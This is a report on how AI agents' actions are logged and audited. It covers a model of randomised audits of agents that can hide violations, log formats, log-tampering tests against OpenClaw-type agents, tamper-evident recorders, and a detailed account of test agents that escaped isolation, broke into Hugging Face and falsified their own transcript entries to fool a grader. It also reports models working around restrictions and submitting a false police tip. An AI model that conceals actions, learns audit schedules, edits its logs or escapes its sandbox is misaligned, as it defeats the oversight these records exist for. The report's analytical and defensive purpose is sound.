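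Sardianos and colleagues describe HANSARD as "an architecture, not a system" and report no test of it. They leave open whether recording all five points is practical at working speed. An agent that finds an unrecorded channel leaves no gap in the numbering. The witnesses keep their signing keys in protected hardware, so HANSARD, like Custos, relies on the hardware's manufacturer.

### Auditing an agent that can conceal

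So far the chance that someone falsified the log has been a fixed number, but in practice it depends on how closely anyone reads the log. *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?* (Gans and Holden, 2026) studies this with an economic model. In the model, an AI agent chooses between an authorised action and an unauthorised one. If it chooses the unauthorised action, it also decides how much effort to put into hiding it, for instance by rewriting its command history. The company that provides the agent decides how often to audit at random and how large a penalty to write into the agent's training objective. The model assumes that the agent knows the odds of an audit and weighs the penalty as the company intended.

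A violation doesn't pay if the expected penalty is at least as large as the gain after the cost of concealment:

audit probability × chance that an audit finds the evidence × penalty ≥ gain − cost of concealment.

This must hold for every method of concealment available to the agent. In the following invented example, a violation gains the agent 10 and the penalty is 1,000.

| Method of concealment | Cost | Gain after cost | Chance that an audit finds the evidence | Audit probability needed |
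|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 10 | 100% | 1% |
| Partial | 4 | 6 | 50% | 1.2% |
| Complete erasure, expensive | 12 | −2 | 0% | None, as it never pays |
| Complete erasure, cheap | 8 | 2 | 0% | No probability is enough |

If erasure costs 12, auditing 1.2% of the agent's work deters every violation, and a penalty of 10,000 would reduce the share needed to 0.12%. If erasure costs 8, the agent still gains 2 whatever the penalty, because no audit will find the violation. These examples illustrate Gans and Holden's main result. Rare audits deter every type of agent if the evidence survives concealment, the agent can't learn beforehand which actions will be audited, and the company can make the penalty large enough. If an agent can erase the evidence for less than it gains from the violation, neither more audits nor larger penalties will deter every type. The last row of the table covers an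 agent that can easily edit the only log of its own actions.

More frequent auditing can also lower the chance of catching an agent that still misbehaves. In the example with expensive erasure, an agent facing a 0.5% audit rate does best to violate openly, because its expected penalty is only 5. At a 0.9% rate, open violation earns 10 − 9 = 1 and partial concealment earns 6 − 4.5 = 1.5, so the agent starts to conceal. Its chance of being caught falls from 0.5% to 0.45%, even though the company audits nearly twice as often.

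If a company tightens its audits and then finds fewer violations, its agents may be behaving better, hiding violations better, or both. Suppose 100 of 1,000 agents violate the rules and audits expose half of them. That leaves 50 violators among the 950 agents with clean records, or 5.3%. After the company tightens its audits, 40 agents violate the rules and audits expose 12, which leaves 28 violators among the 988 agents with clean records, or 2.8%. A clean record is now more trustworthy, even though the share of violators caught has fallen from 50% to 30%.

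An agent can avoid penalties if it learns which actions will be audited and violates the rules only on the others. Suppose a violation gains it 10 points, and finding out whether its next action will be audited takes away 2. The agent then comes out ahead on average unless the company audits at least 80% of actions, however large the penalty. Rare audits with severe penalties are the cheapest for the company, but they also give the agent the most reason to look for the audit schedule.

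When the evidence can't be protected, Gans and Holden recommend reducing the gain from a violation or making concealment harder. One way to reduce the gain is to reward agents for stopping. If an agent with an impossible task earns nothing for giving up and can lose only the task's reward if caught, it has no reason not to try an unauthorised route. They apply their model to the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face and conclude that the evidence of the main violation survived the agents' attempts to alter it. In their view, the penalty was too small, and the agents had an incentive to learn how the runs would be graded because the grading method was fixed in advance.

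The result is a theorem that assumes the agent responds to penalties as modeled. Gans and Holden acknowledge that a stated penalty may not change how a real agent ranks its actions, and that an agent may give up nothing to conceal its actions when it uses the provider's computers to do so. Easy concealment would put more real systems in the bottom row of the table.

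## Logs of AI agents' tool calls compared with session recordings

How easily an AI agent can falsify the record of its own actions depends on which programs write that record and where they run. In the earlier example, rkhan asks an agent on her laptop to free disk space on files1, and the agent deletes orders.db. Her request passes through several programs on its way to the file, and each can keep a log.

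### The path of a tool call

The deletion takes six steps:

1. The harness on the laptop sends the model rkhan's request, the conversation so far and a description of each tool the agent may use. The model usually runs on its provider's computers.
2. The model returns a structured request. It contains the name of a tool, `run_command`, the arguments `files1` and `rm /srv/orders.db`, and an identifier, `call_17`.
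3. The harness checks the request against its rules, may ask rkhan to approve it, and passes it to the tool.
4. The tool connects to files1 with rkhan's SSH key and runs the command. It may be part of the harness or belong to a separate program, a tool server.
5. The kernel on files1 removes the file.
6. The tool returns exit code 0, meaning success. The harness adds this result to the conversation and sends it all back to the model, which chooses the next action.

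The model provider, the harness, the tool server and the operating system of files1 can each record part of this. If the agent then deleted the backup, the cloud service storing it could also log that request.

The provider's log would contain the model's request and the result the harness reported, but the provider can't see the disk. The harness's log, called the transcript, would contain the same messages plus any rule check or approval. The tool server's log would contain the command it ran, which could differ from the one the model requested. Only the kernel on files1 observes the deletion itself, and its log would link the deletion to rkhan's account.

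In an ordinary SSH session, the person who chooses the command also holds the key, but Surapani and colleagues point out that with an agent, the model that chooses the command may be separate from the program that holds the credential. The identifier `call_17` isn't part of the SSH command, so it doesn't reach files1, and an investigator has to match the transcript to the kernel's log by time and content.

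The provider's log can help if someone later edits the transcript on the laptop. The harness resends the conversation so far at each step, so the provider receives a new copy of every result until the run ends. An investigator could compare those copies with the transcript if the provider kept them. However, the copies would show only what the harness sent, and an agent that runs its model locally has no outside provider.

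### What an entry contains

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that defines common formats for monitoring software. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* list the fields for a tool call. The only field that every entry must have is the name of the operation, `execute_tool`, and a failed call also needs an error type. The conventions recommend adding the tool's name, type, description and call identifier. A basic entry for the deletion might contain:

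`gen_ai.operation.name=execute_tool gen_ai.tool.name=run_command gen_ai.tool.call.id=call_17`

When an agent runs a command on a machine, OpenTelemetry's default record of the tool call shows that it ran one, but not which. The arguments, the result, and the instructions and messages that the model received are all optional fields. OpenTelemetry advises against recording them by default because they are often large and sensitive. The fields for a tool call also don't name the person the agent was working for. These choices suit developers measuring speed and errors, but an investigator needs the optional fields, which somebody must have turned on before the incident.

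Sharif (2026), in *Agent Audit Trail*, proposes a format meant for auditors. It is a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes technical standards for the internet. Sharif submitted the first version in March as an individual, and the IETF had not endorsed it. The August version has twelve mandatory fields. In shortened form, with invented values, an entry for the deletion might read:

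```
{
  "timestamp": "2026-09-14T14:03:05.120Z",
  "agent_id": "urn:agent:disk-helper.example",
  "action_type": "tool_call",
  "action_detail": {
    "tool_name": "run_command",
    "parameters_hash": "5f1c09..."
  },
  "outcome": "success",
  "trust_level": "L0",
  "record_phase": "post_execution",
  "prev_hash": "b27e44..."
}
```

The last field links the entry to the one before it in a hash chain. `L0` means that the agent has no cryptographic identity.

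The entry contains a hash of the arguments because the draft forbids raw inputs and outputs in the trail for privacy reasons. An investigator who already suspects `rm /srv/orders.db` can hash the same arguments and compare, but one who has no idea what the agent did learns only that it ran something. The draft allows organisations to keep the raw data in a separate system, and investigators would need that data for most questions.

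The `record_phase` field shows whether the writer made the entry before, during or after the action. A log written afterwards can't prove that a safety check came first, so the draft requires an entry before execution when a policy check blocks an action. For systems that EU law classes as high-risk, any action that changes outside data needs an entry both before and after it.

But the writer fills in this field, so it may be false. In the draft's own example, one entry is marked as written before a sanctions check, yet it includes the check's duration, 145 milliseconds, which nobody could have known in advance. The draft's validation rules wouldn't detect this, because they check whether the stated phase is allowed for that type of action.

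Sharif lets an agent with no identity, or only a self-issued one, write its own log, but says agents with a verified identity should have a separate recorder, such as a gateway. Sharif argues that a separate recorder has no incentive to omit or alter entries. However, an employer who owns the gateway does have that incentive if the employer is the one accused.

### What investigators recovered from OpenClaw

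OpenClaw is an open-source personal assistant that people run on their own machines and instruct through messaging services such as Telegram. For *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (2026), Gruber and Hilgert installed it on a virtual machine, copied the disk after each action and compared successive copies to see which files had changed.

The transcript was the most informative source. OpenClaw keeps it as a text file in a hidden folder in the user's home directory. For each tool call, one entry contains the tool's name, the arguments and an identifier. A later entry repeats the identifier and adds the output, an error flag and the time. For a shell command, that second entry may also include the exit code and duration. In rkhan's case, the two entries would contain the full `rm` command and the reply from files1.

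Messages from Telegram also carry the sender's name and account number, so the transcript can show which account made a request. When someone deletes a conversation through OpenClaw, the software only renames the transcript file, so an investigator can still read it.

While it runs, OpenClaw writes a second log that includes the start and end of each tool call. Gruber and Hilgert suggest comparing this log with the transcript, because a call that appears only in the log may be a sign of tampering. The comparison has to happen soon, because OpenClaw deletes log files older than 24 hours when it starts up.

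The disk didn't hold a permanent copy of the exact text the model received before each action. OpenClaw assembles that text from messages, settings and memory files, which change over time. An investigator can recover earlier versions of some files from the transcript, because it contains what the agent read and wrote through its tools. But if rkhan changed a memory file in a text editor, the transcript would not record the change.

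Instructions can be misattributed even when every entry is accurate. OpenClaw can start a second agent to handle part of a task. The first agent writes the second agent's instructions, but the second agent's transcript labels them "user". An investigator who read only that transcript could attribute them to rkhan.

To describe how far an action came from the agent itself, Gruber and Hilgert propose four categories. Applied to the deletion of orders.db, they are:

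- **Directly instructed:** rkhan asked the agent to delete orders.db.
- **Interpretively derived:** she asked for more disk space, and the agent chose the file.
- **Autonomously initiated:** the agent started a cleanup without a request from her.
- **Indeterminate:** the surviving records don't support any of the other three.

The scale is useful because "the agent did it" could mean any of its first three categories. The scale has no clear category for a deletion that results from prompt injection. Calling the deletion autonomous would hide the attacker's role, and calling it instructed would suggest that rkhan ordered it. Gruber and Hilgert do not report testing whether different examiners would put the same action in the same category.

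OpenClaw's records are better than those of some other agents. Gruber and Hilgert compared their findings with an earlier study of AutoGen, Microsoft's software for building groups of agents. That study recovered no structured entries for tool calls, partly because AutoGen's developers had dropped its runtime logging.

### Logs that the agent can overwrite

These files are useful evidence only if nobody has altered them. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) compares agents of OpenClaw's type with ordinary operating systems. An operating system can protect a log with strict file permissions, or with a setting that lets programs add entries but not change old ones. Most of the agents keep their log in a plain file that a malicious tool can overwrite. In many of them, the tools and the log writer run with the same permissions, so no lower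 layer stops a tool from editing the log.

Pirch and colleagues tested four agents, using a separate monitor in the kernel to see whether each attack reached its goal. For log tampering, the attacker could only send messages to the agent. The attack succeeded against three of the four:

- OpenClaw itself
- IronClaw, a rewritten version designed for security
- NemoClaw, which runs OpenClaw inside an isolated container

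The attack failed against Nanobot, a deliberately small agent. The researchers had turned on its sandbox, which restricts what the agent's tools can reach and is off by default. NemoClaw's container protected much of the host machine but not the log, presumably because the agent could still reach the log from inside the container.

rkhan needed root access to alter the kernel's log on files1. An outsider who can message one of these three agents may need only to get it to edit its own log.

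Pirch and colleagues counted an attack as successful if any of three attempts worked, so their test shows that tampering is possible but not how often it happens. They also left out coding assistants such as Claude Code, which they consider more tightly controlled. All four agents let one user extract another user's conversations, so anything added to a transcript to make the log fuller could leak in the same way.

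### Transcripts and session recordings side by side

The table compares a gateway's recording of a human session with the transcript of an agent like OpenClaw.

| | Gateway recording of a person | Transcript of an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Recording point | An intermediate machine that the user doesn't control | The harness, often on the machine where the agent acts |
| Identity | The user's account and address | The agent's session and model, and sometimes the account that sent the request |
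| Completeness | Typed commands and screen output, but not what scripts do | Calls through the harness, but not everything the called programs do |
| Integrity | Out of the user's reach, though the gateway's owner may be able to alter it | Often a plain file that the agent's tools can overwrite |
| Stated reasons | Usually none | Often some of the model's reasoning, which may omit the real cause |
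| Volume | About 20 kilobytes for a minute of simple typing | 500 to 800 bytes per entry in Sharif's basic format, and far more with full inputs and results |
| Repeatability | A script usually does the same thing again if its inputs are the same | The same request can lead to different actions |

The transcript is much easier to search than a gateway's recording. A gateway records keystrokes and screen text, so a reviewer has to work out where a command begins, whether the user corrected it and which output belongs to it. The transcript stores the final command, its arguments and its result in separate fields.

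The transcript can also contain more context than the session recording. The gateway recording of the maintenance session did not include the text of cleanup.sh, but an agent that read the script before running it would leave that text in the transcript, along with any note telling it to delete the database. Reading the transcript is often the only way to discover a prompt injection.

Like a gateway recording, a transcript doesn't show what a script does. An agent with a general command tool can make this gap much larger by writing a program that performs a thousand actions and starting it with one call. The transcript would contain the program's text if the agent wrote it through a tool, but an investigator would need the kernel's log to learn which actions succeeded.

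The biggest disadvantage of the transcript is that the harness may write it on a machine the agent can access. A company that makes its staff connect through a gateway has accepted that people shouldn't keep the only record of their own sessions. It abandons that rule if it gives an agent, which can work much faster than a person, a shell on the laptop where the harness stores the transcript. Sending the agent's connections through the same gateway would restore an outside record of its commands, but not of the messages that led to them.

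### Stated reasons

A transcript may contain a reason for the deletion that the model wrote before acting, such as "orders.db looks like an old export". An employer investigating a person usually has to ask for the reason afterwards, when the person may have a motive to invent one.

The stated reason may still not be the cause of the agent's action. OpenClaw stores whatever reasoning the provider sends, and Gruber and Hilgert note that the providers of Claude and Gemini send summaries, with the full reasoning encrypted. Gruber and Hilgert also cite studies in which models often failed to mention information that had influenced their answers. An investigator can use the sentence about an old export as a lead, for instance by checking whether the agent had looked at the file's date, but the sentence is weak evidence that the agent would have left a newer file alone.

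Software can try to trace an agent's action to the part of the transcript it was based on. Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Agent Actions Through Query-Conditioned Attribution*, give the example of an agent that cancels a flight. An auditor might ask which policy allowed the cancellation or where the booking number came from, and the answers are in different parts of the conversation. They built a test of 1,396 such questions, each with one correct source. Their best system found the right source 64.5% of the time, compared with 60.4% for the strongest of the leading commercial models they tested.

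Liu and colleagues distinguish finding this basis from finding what happened inside the model. If their system traces the deletion to a note in a file, the note contained a relevant instruction, but the agent might have deleted the database without the note. The best system chose the wrong source in more than a third of cases, so an investigator should use its answer only to decide which part of a long transcript to read first.

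### Running the agent again

Repeating the run without the note may not settle the cause, because Gruber and Hilgert found that OpenClaw could act differently even when they kept everything under their control fixed. When asked for a reminder, it sometimes created a scheduled job and sometimes changed a file that it checks regularly. The model's output varies, the text it receives can differ slightly, and outside services may respond differently. Settings files and folder structures stayed the same across runs, so an investigator can still rely on a fixed list of places to look.

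Running the agent many times can give a probability that the note contributed to the deletion. Suppose the agent deletes orders.db in 30 of 100 runs with the note and in 2 of 100 without it. The note accounts for roughly 28 of the 30 deletions, so it very probably contributed to the original one. HANSARD requires replaying an episode before naming a cause, which would need this kind of statistical test for most agents.

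Such a test needs the same version of the model and the same starting text, which OpenClaw doesn't permanently store. Investigators also have to run the test on copies of the files1 and of any outside services the agent used.

### Agent Flight Recorder

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) presents a logger designed to settle disputes about what an agent did. The logger intercepts each action and stores eight fields, which the table applies to orders.db.

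| Field | What it could contain |
|---|---|
| Intent | The `rm` command that the model proposed |
| Policy evaluation | The rule that checked the command, its version and its verdict |
| Human approval | Who approved the command, when, and the wording of the prompt they saw |
| Execution | The exact command sent to the tool |
| Effects | The exit code and any output or error |
| Context provenance | Hashes of the documents the agent had retrieved, the earlier results it used, and whether it was working on a live or a test system |
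| Code provenance | Hashes identifying the versions of the agent and its tools |
| Delegation provenance | Which agent passed on the task, and with what authority |

Logging the command the agent requested separately from the command that ran would show whether the harness had changed it. The approval field could help establish what rkhan knew. If she approved a prompt that read "Delete /srv/orders.db?", she would find it hard to claim she thought the agent was only clearing temporary files. Her approval would be much weaker evidence of what she knew if the prompt read "Continue cleanup?"

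The recorder deliberately leaves out the model's reasoning. Bindschaedler and colleagues argue that reasoning varies between models and versions, that it raises privacy and intellectual property concerns, and that a provider's contract may forbid customers to log it. Leaving it out keeps a doubtful explanation from looking like verified evidence, but investigators lose a possible lead.

In tests on artificial workloads, the full system took a median of 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event. These figures are totals, although the paper describes them as the overhead the system adds. Plain logging took 20 microseconds and 272 bytes in the same paper's measurements, so the full system added about 27 microseconds and 240 bytes. Every hundredth event took longer, up to about 30 milliseconds, because the recorder then closed a batch of entries and signed a summary of it. Neither delay matters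 much for an agent that waits seconds for a model to reply.

The recorder links its entries in a hash chain and builds a Merkle tree for each batch of 100. It then publishes a 32-byte value for each batch on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain. Bindschaedler and colleagues tried four kinds of tampering, each at ten positions in a log of 10,000 events:

- **Edits and deletions:** the hash chain alone detected nine of ten, missing only the last entry. The batch summaries caught that one too.
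- **Reordering:** the hash chain detected every case.
- **Forks (different versions of the log for different readers):** only comparison with the published values detected these, and it did so every time.

These attacks were fairly easy to detect, because the attacker in the test evidently hadn't recomputed the rest of the chain. An intruder who controls the machine could recompute it and rebuild the local batch summaries as well. The published values would still expose the change, so they matter much more than the results for edits and deletions suggest.

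The test log also divided exactly into batches of 100, so even its last entry was in a finished batch. In normal use, up to 99 recent entries would not yet be covered by a published value, and an intruder could rewrite them. Smaller batches shorten this delay but cost more. The researchers estimate that publishing values for 100,000 events would cost $2.30 in batches of 100 and about $23 in batches of ten.

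Completeness is an explicit "non-goal" of the design. The recorder can't log an action that bypasses it, and nobody can tell from the log alone that an event is missing from within a batch. If the agent used a recorded call to start a background program that then deleted the backup through the cloud provider's API, the log would have no entry for the deletion. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest, as future work, running the recorder in protected hardware, which could prove to an outsider that nobody had modified it.

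### Records that nobody reads in time

Structured entries are easier to search than plain logs. In one test of Agent Flight Recorder, a keyword search for safety checks in a plain log returned 79 entries, of which one was relevant. A query on the recorder's own fields returned only that entry. Bindschaedler and colleagues had planted the incident and chosen the queries, so the advantage could be much smaller for an investigator who doesn't know what to look for.

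In October 2026, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, about actions its Claude models had taken on real websites during tests and internal work. In most cases, the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 had submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The police marked the tip as spam and, according to Fortune, called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable".

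Enough of a record of the July incident evidently survived for Anthropic to describe it in October, but that record didn't help anyone respond during the two months before the company detected and reported it. Anthropic considered the effects of the incidents minimal, yet it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Suspending access is more reliable than keeping better logs because it prevents the action, although it also makes the tests less realistic.

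Reading a small random sample is a poor way to find rare actions. If an agent misbehaves in 50 runs and reviewers read a random 1% of all its runs, they have only about a 39% chance of reading at least one of the 50. Automatic alerts are better at finding actions that somebody anticipated, such as submissions to a government website. They can also run on the gateway's record, so they needn't depend on a transcript that the agent could have changed.

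### Legal duties to keep agents' logs

The European Union's AI Act requires logging for high-risk AI systems, such as those that employers use to screen job applicants. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Article 19 requires the provider to keep the logs that it controls, normally for at least six months, and Article 26 requires the same of the organisation using the system. An agent that only frees disk space would probably fall outside these rules.

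The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these duties, and Sharif's draft still gives that date. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone the duties to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as recruitment software, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

Article 12 requires logging but, as Bindschaedler and colleagues note, doesn't prescribe cryptographic protection against tampering. None of the three articles requires the log to be written independently of the system it records. They would therefore let a company keep a transcript for six months in a file that the agent could rewrite on the first day. Other parts of the Act, such as its cybersecurity requirements, may rule this out for a particular system.

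In February 2026, NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence published a concept paper on agents' identity and authorisation, in which it asked how organisations can make agents log their actions in a tamper-proof and verifiable way. An older NIST control, storing audit records on a physically separate system, is part of the answer. The harness on rkhan's laptop could follow it by sending each entry to a server where the agent had no account.

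## The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face in four sets of records

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In the test, ExploitGym, an agent must exploit a specified flaw in a program and retrieve a secret string, called a flag, as proof. Many of the tasks were impossible. OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but they began leaving one another messages on Artifactory, a server that supplied their software packages, and reached the internet through it. There they found Hugging Face credentials that users had left exposed. Between 11 and 13 July they used those credentials, and flaws in Hugging Face's software, to run commands on its production servers and copy private data.

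Both companies recorded the attack before either knew the other was involved. An investigator can therefore compare records with different owners. In the files1 example, the employer could do this only for the upload.

### Who wrote and held the records

| Record | Writer | Holder | Extent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face's reconstruction | Hugging Face's servers, and the agents on a third party's sandbox | Hugging Face | About 17,600 actions in 6,280 clusters |
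| Transcripts | OpenAI's testing system | OpenAI | About 1,300 that outside investigators read |
| Message board | The agents, on a server that OpenAI ran | OpenAI | Over 70,000 messages and files |
| Public traces | The agents | Public web services | Over 500 items in one study |

Hugging Face reconstructed the intrusion from its own servers' logs of what reached them and from logs the agents left in a sandbox. A customer of the cloud company Modal had set up the sandbox for running code, and the agents took it over and launched the attack from it. Hugging Face recovered some of the agents' logs while it was stopping the intrusion. Schneier (2026) reproduces Hugging Face's summary in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*. The reconstruction includes only the actions that Hugging Face could recover, which run from 02:28 UTC on 9 July to 14:14 on 13 July.

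The agents had root access on the sandbox, so they could have altered or deleted its logs before Hugging Face got them. Hugging Face's own logs can be used to check actions that reached its servers, but not work that stayed inside the sandbox. Those logs may not be fully reliable either, because OpenAI reports that the agents also obtained root access on at least one Hugging Face production machine.

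The transcripts contain each agent's actions and reasoning. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is the main outside account of them. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices and also received a copy of the message board. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, and it limited them to thirty direct quotations of the agents' reasoning.

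The public traces are files that the agents left in open repositories, partly to pass data to one another. The security company HiddenLayer collected more than 500 of them for its *Field Artifacts from the July 2026 Agent Intrusion*. The traces are the only one of the four sets of records that outsiders could check without asking either company. They are also the most haphazard set, because the agents chose what to leave, and OpenAI later preserved and then removed the files from one of the services. Some of the repositories were on Hugging Face's platform, so even these traces aren't fully independent of the two companies.

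### How the two companies matched their records

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, described an attack by an autonomous agent system, but the company could not identify the model behind it. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected.

On 19 July a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity on its own network. According to OpenAI, its staff then found Hugging Face credentials among files saved from an account the agents had used on another company's storage service. Hugging Face confirmed on 20 July that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack. It had also found the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server and the same storage account during its own investigation.

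The matching credentials alone would have been fairly weak evidence, because some of those the agents used had been public and a second intruder could have found them too. The server name and the storage account made a coincidence much less likely. Hugging Face had also published its description of the attack four days earlier, so it couldn't have adjusted it to fit OpenAI's records.

By then, OpenAI had held much of the evidence for over a week. In late June its staff had traced a security alert to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using Artifactory as a message board, but the on-call team advised that there was no need to stop the run. OpenAI says its current monitoring of models' reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

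### Which transcripts the investigators saw

OpenAI chose the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues read, which greatly affected what they found. They started with about 80 transcripts and soon had about 285, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. To test that set, they took 15 messages about the Hugging Face attack from the board and looked for the agents that had written them. They found three, and OpenAI found six after a more careful search. OpenAI then repeated the test on about 300 messages and traced a quarter of them.

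For the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which the investigators already had. The new selection rule covered every ExploitGym run by either of the two models involved, from 7 to 13 July, that mentioned the board's location. The investigators did not learn that agents had falsified some entries until they had this larger set. A report based on the first 285 transcripts would have missed this, even if every statement in it had been accurate.

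Wijk and colleagues then tested the full set of about 1,300. They drew 100 messages at random from the board and had an AI model search the transcripts for the action that wrote each one. It found the exact action for 93. For six more it found only the agent, mostly because the transcript broke off early or a reset had erased part of it. (The categories in their table add up to 101, so one message probably appears twice.) They concluded that the agents in their set were responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity, and that the transcripts contained a bit over 90% of it. With a sample of 100, the share of messages traceable to an exact action could be from about 86% to 97%.

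OpenAI attested that the transcripts were unredacted, and the investigators noticed no sign of redaction. The tracing test provides better evidence on whether whole transcripts were missing. If OpenAI had withheld an agent's transcript, that agent's messages would have stayed on the board but could not have been traced to an author. Only one of the 100 sampled messages could not be traced. If OpenAI had withheld the transcripts behind 5% of the messages, a sample of 100 would have contained at least two untraceable messages about 96% of the time.

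But OpenAI also held the board and could have deleted the matching messages from it. Other agents' replies would still have been there, so deleting the messages consistently would have taken considerable work. The more practical limitation is that the test counts only messages on this board, so it would miss an agent that joined the attack without posting there. The agents also communicated through other parts of Artifactory and through outside services, although the investigators think these carried a small minority of the traffic.

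### Putting times on the actions

The transcripts gave approximate start and end times for each run but no times for individual actions. OpenAI told the investigators that it couldn't reconstruct those times in the time available, so they estimated them from moments when an agent saw a clock. Suppose an agent saw 10:00 at step 100 and 10:30 at step 160. An action at step 120 is a third of the way between them, so its estimated time is 10:10.

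To check the method, they hid about 139,000 of the known times one by one and estimated each from its neighbours. The median error was about 12 seconds, 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes, and the worst error was about nine hours. This test overstates the method's accuracy, because known times tend to occur in clusters, where estimating is easy.

OpenAI also looked up the exact times of 20 actions. The investigators' times were right to within seconds for the ten actions where an agent had seen a clock, and to within a few minutes for the other ten, which were estimates. With only ten estimates checked, up to a quarter of all such estimates could still be off by more than a few minutes.

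OpenAI's technical report, which came out on the same day as the investigators' report, gives its own times for the main events.

| Event | Wijk and colleagues | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| An agent posts working Hugging Face credentials | About 09:40, 10 July | 09:41 |
| A Hugging Face server first returns internal data | About 04:40, 11 July | 04:38 |
| An agent first runs a command on a Hugging Face server | About 16:00, 11 July | 16:07 |

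The times agree well. Both columns come from OpenAI's records, however, so the agreement supports the estimating method but doesn't independently confirm the events.

The two accounts differ on other details. OpenAI counts 14 credentials in the first event, while Wijk and colleagues mention two. OpenAI puts the first message on the message board at 16:01 on 8 July, but Wijk and colleagues put it at about 23:00. They add that the agent that started the board had discovered seven hours earlier that it could create folders on the server, and had made some as a test. Since the agents wrote their messages as folder names, OpenAI's 16:01 entry is probably one of those tests. The transcript shows why the agent created the folders, which the server's log would not show, since it would record only that someone had created them.

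Hugging Face's reconstruction also starts six hours before OpenAI's first record of code running on the Modal customer's sandbox, at 08:30 on 9 July. Hugging Face counted submissions to the sandbox as well as commands, so its earliest entries may be failed attempts.

### The copy of the message board

OpenAI copied the board on 20 July. OpenAI says agents had obtained administrator credentials for Artifactory on 13 July, so for a week they may have been able to edit or delete what others had written. Wijk and colleagues found that agents tried to delete messages, but they found no successful attempts and saw little reason for agents to want to do this. They think it unlikely that agents materially changed the board. But their transcripts stop on 13 July, apart from a few that run slightly later, so they couldn't check what agents did with administrator access on 19 July, when agents broke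 further into OpenAI's systems.

OpenAI's staff were also changing the server. In the first hours of 20 July, they disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages. That was a reasonable way to contain the agents, but an investigator would want to know whether the copy was made before or after staff disabled the repositories.

The evidence does not include an earlier board, which agents had used since May. After an outage on 4 July, OpenAI moved to a new, empty server. Wijk and colleagues report that, according to OpenAI, the move erased the old messages, while OpenAI writes that it preserved the old server's storage. Both statements can be true if the messages disappeared from the agents' view but survive in an archive. The investigators saw one transcript from that period and no messages.

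The names on the board were also unreliable, because any agent could post under any name. On 13 July one agent accidentally posted as another and set off an action that it hadn't intended. Agents then began to sign messages, and by the end of the day 19 of them had published public keys and signed 429 messages, less than 1% of the total. But nothing linked a key to a particular agent, and at least one agent acted on a signed message without checking it. The investigators could trace almost any message to the run that produced it once they had the larger set of transcripts.

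### Falsified entries

In at least 96 of the transcripts, or over 7%, some of the commands shown were not the ones that ran. Wijk and colleagues describe all the cases they found as small, obvious tests. The true number is probably somewhat higher, because the AI model used to search for them missed some known cases.

The agents had reason to experiment with this because they believed that an automated grader would read their transcripts and fail them if they had obtained the flag in the wrong way. OpenAI ran no such check, but the belief gave them good reason to falsify the steps that led to their answers, so the entries recording those steps deserve the most suspicion. The agents had much less reason to falsify their part in the attack on Hugging Face, which many of them discussed openly in their reasoning.

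Wijk and colleagues give two reasons for thinking that nobody falsified transcripts on a large scale. First, falsification that left no trace would have been far more advanced than the tests they saw, so they would expect to find some attempts of intermediate quality, and they found none. Second, they saw no message on the board announcing such a success, although they didn't search for one thoroughly. The first reason is fairly strong, because the agents developed these methods together and shared their results. It would be stronger if the search software had not missed known attempts.

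OpenAI acknowledges that its models tried to tamper with their outputs and message logs, but says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors see. This is hard to reconcile with the report by Wijk and colleagues, who found altered results in the transcripts that OpenAI gave them. They guess that a grader checking the agents' methods would have read similar transcripts.

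Both accounts could be correct if OpenAI's graders and monitors read a different log, or if none of them was reading the transcripts at the time. ExploitGym's grader, as OpenAI had set it up, didn't check how an agent had obtained its flag. OpenAI says its monitoring of models' reasoning had concentrated on internal coding work instead of research runs like these. If no grader or monitor was reading the transcripts, OpenAI's statement would be accurate but no reason to trust them.

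OpenAI could settle this by identifying the log that its monitors read and publishing what it contains for one of the 96 cases. Until it does, Wijk and colleagues' finding should carry more weight because it is specific and includes a count.

Hugging Face's records would allow a better test for falsification. An investigator could pick a few hundred of the 17,600 actions at random and look for each one in the transcripts. If an agent had disguised a command that reached Hugging Face, the command would appear in Hugging Face's log but not in OpenAI's. Wijk and colleagues worked from the transcripts and the board, and took some technical details of the attack from the two companies' published timelines.

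### AI models as readers of the logs

Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word), so three people couldn't read them in six days. Wijk and colleagues gave most of the work to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. These agents searched every transcript for twelve kinds of behaviour and wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis. The investigators then read selected passages themselves.

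They list several mistakes that they caught, some of them late:

- One agent left out a large amount of data when it made a figure.
- Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts.
- A search for agents that had considered warning a human returned ten cases, of which only three to six were real.
- An early search for deception missed the falsified entries altogether.

The model also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless description, but the summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators asked a second agent to review the case, it suggested that the first had overstated the problem, partly because other agents on the board had approved the submission.

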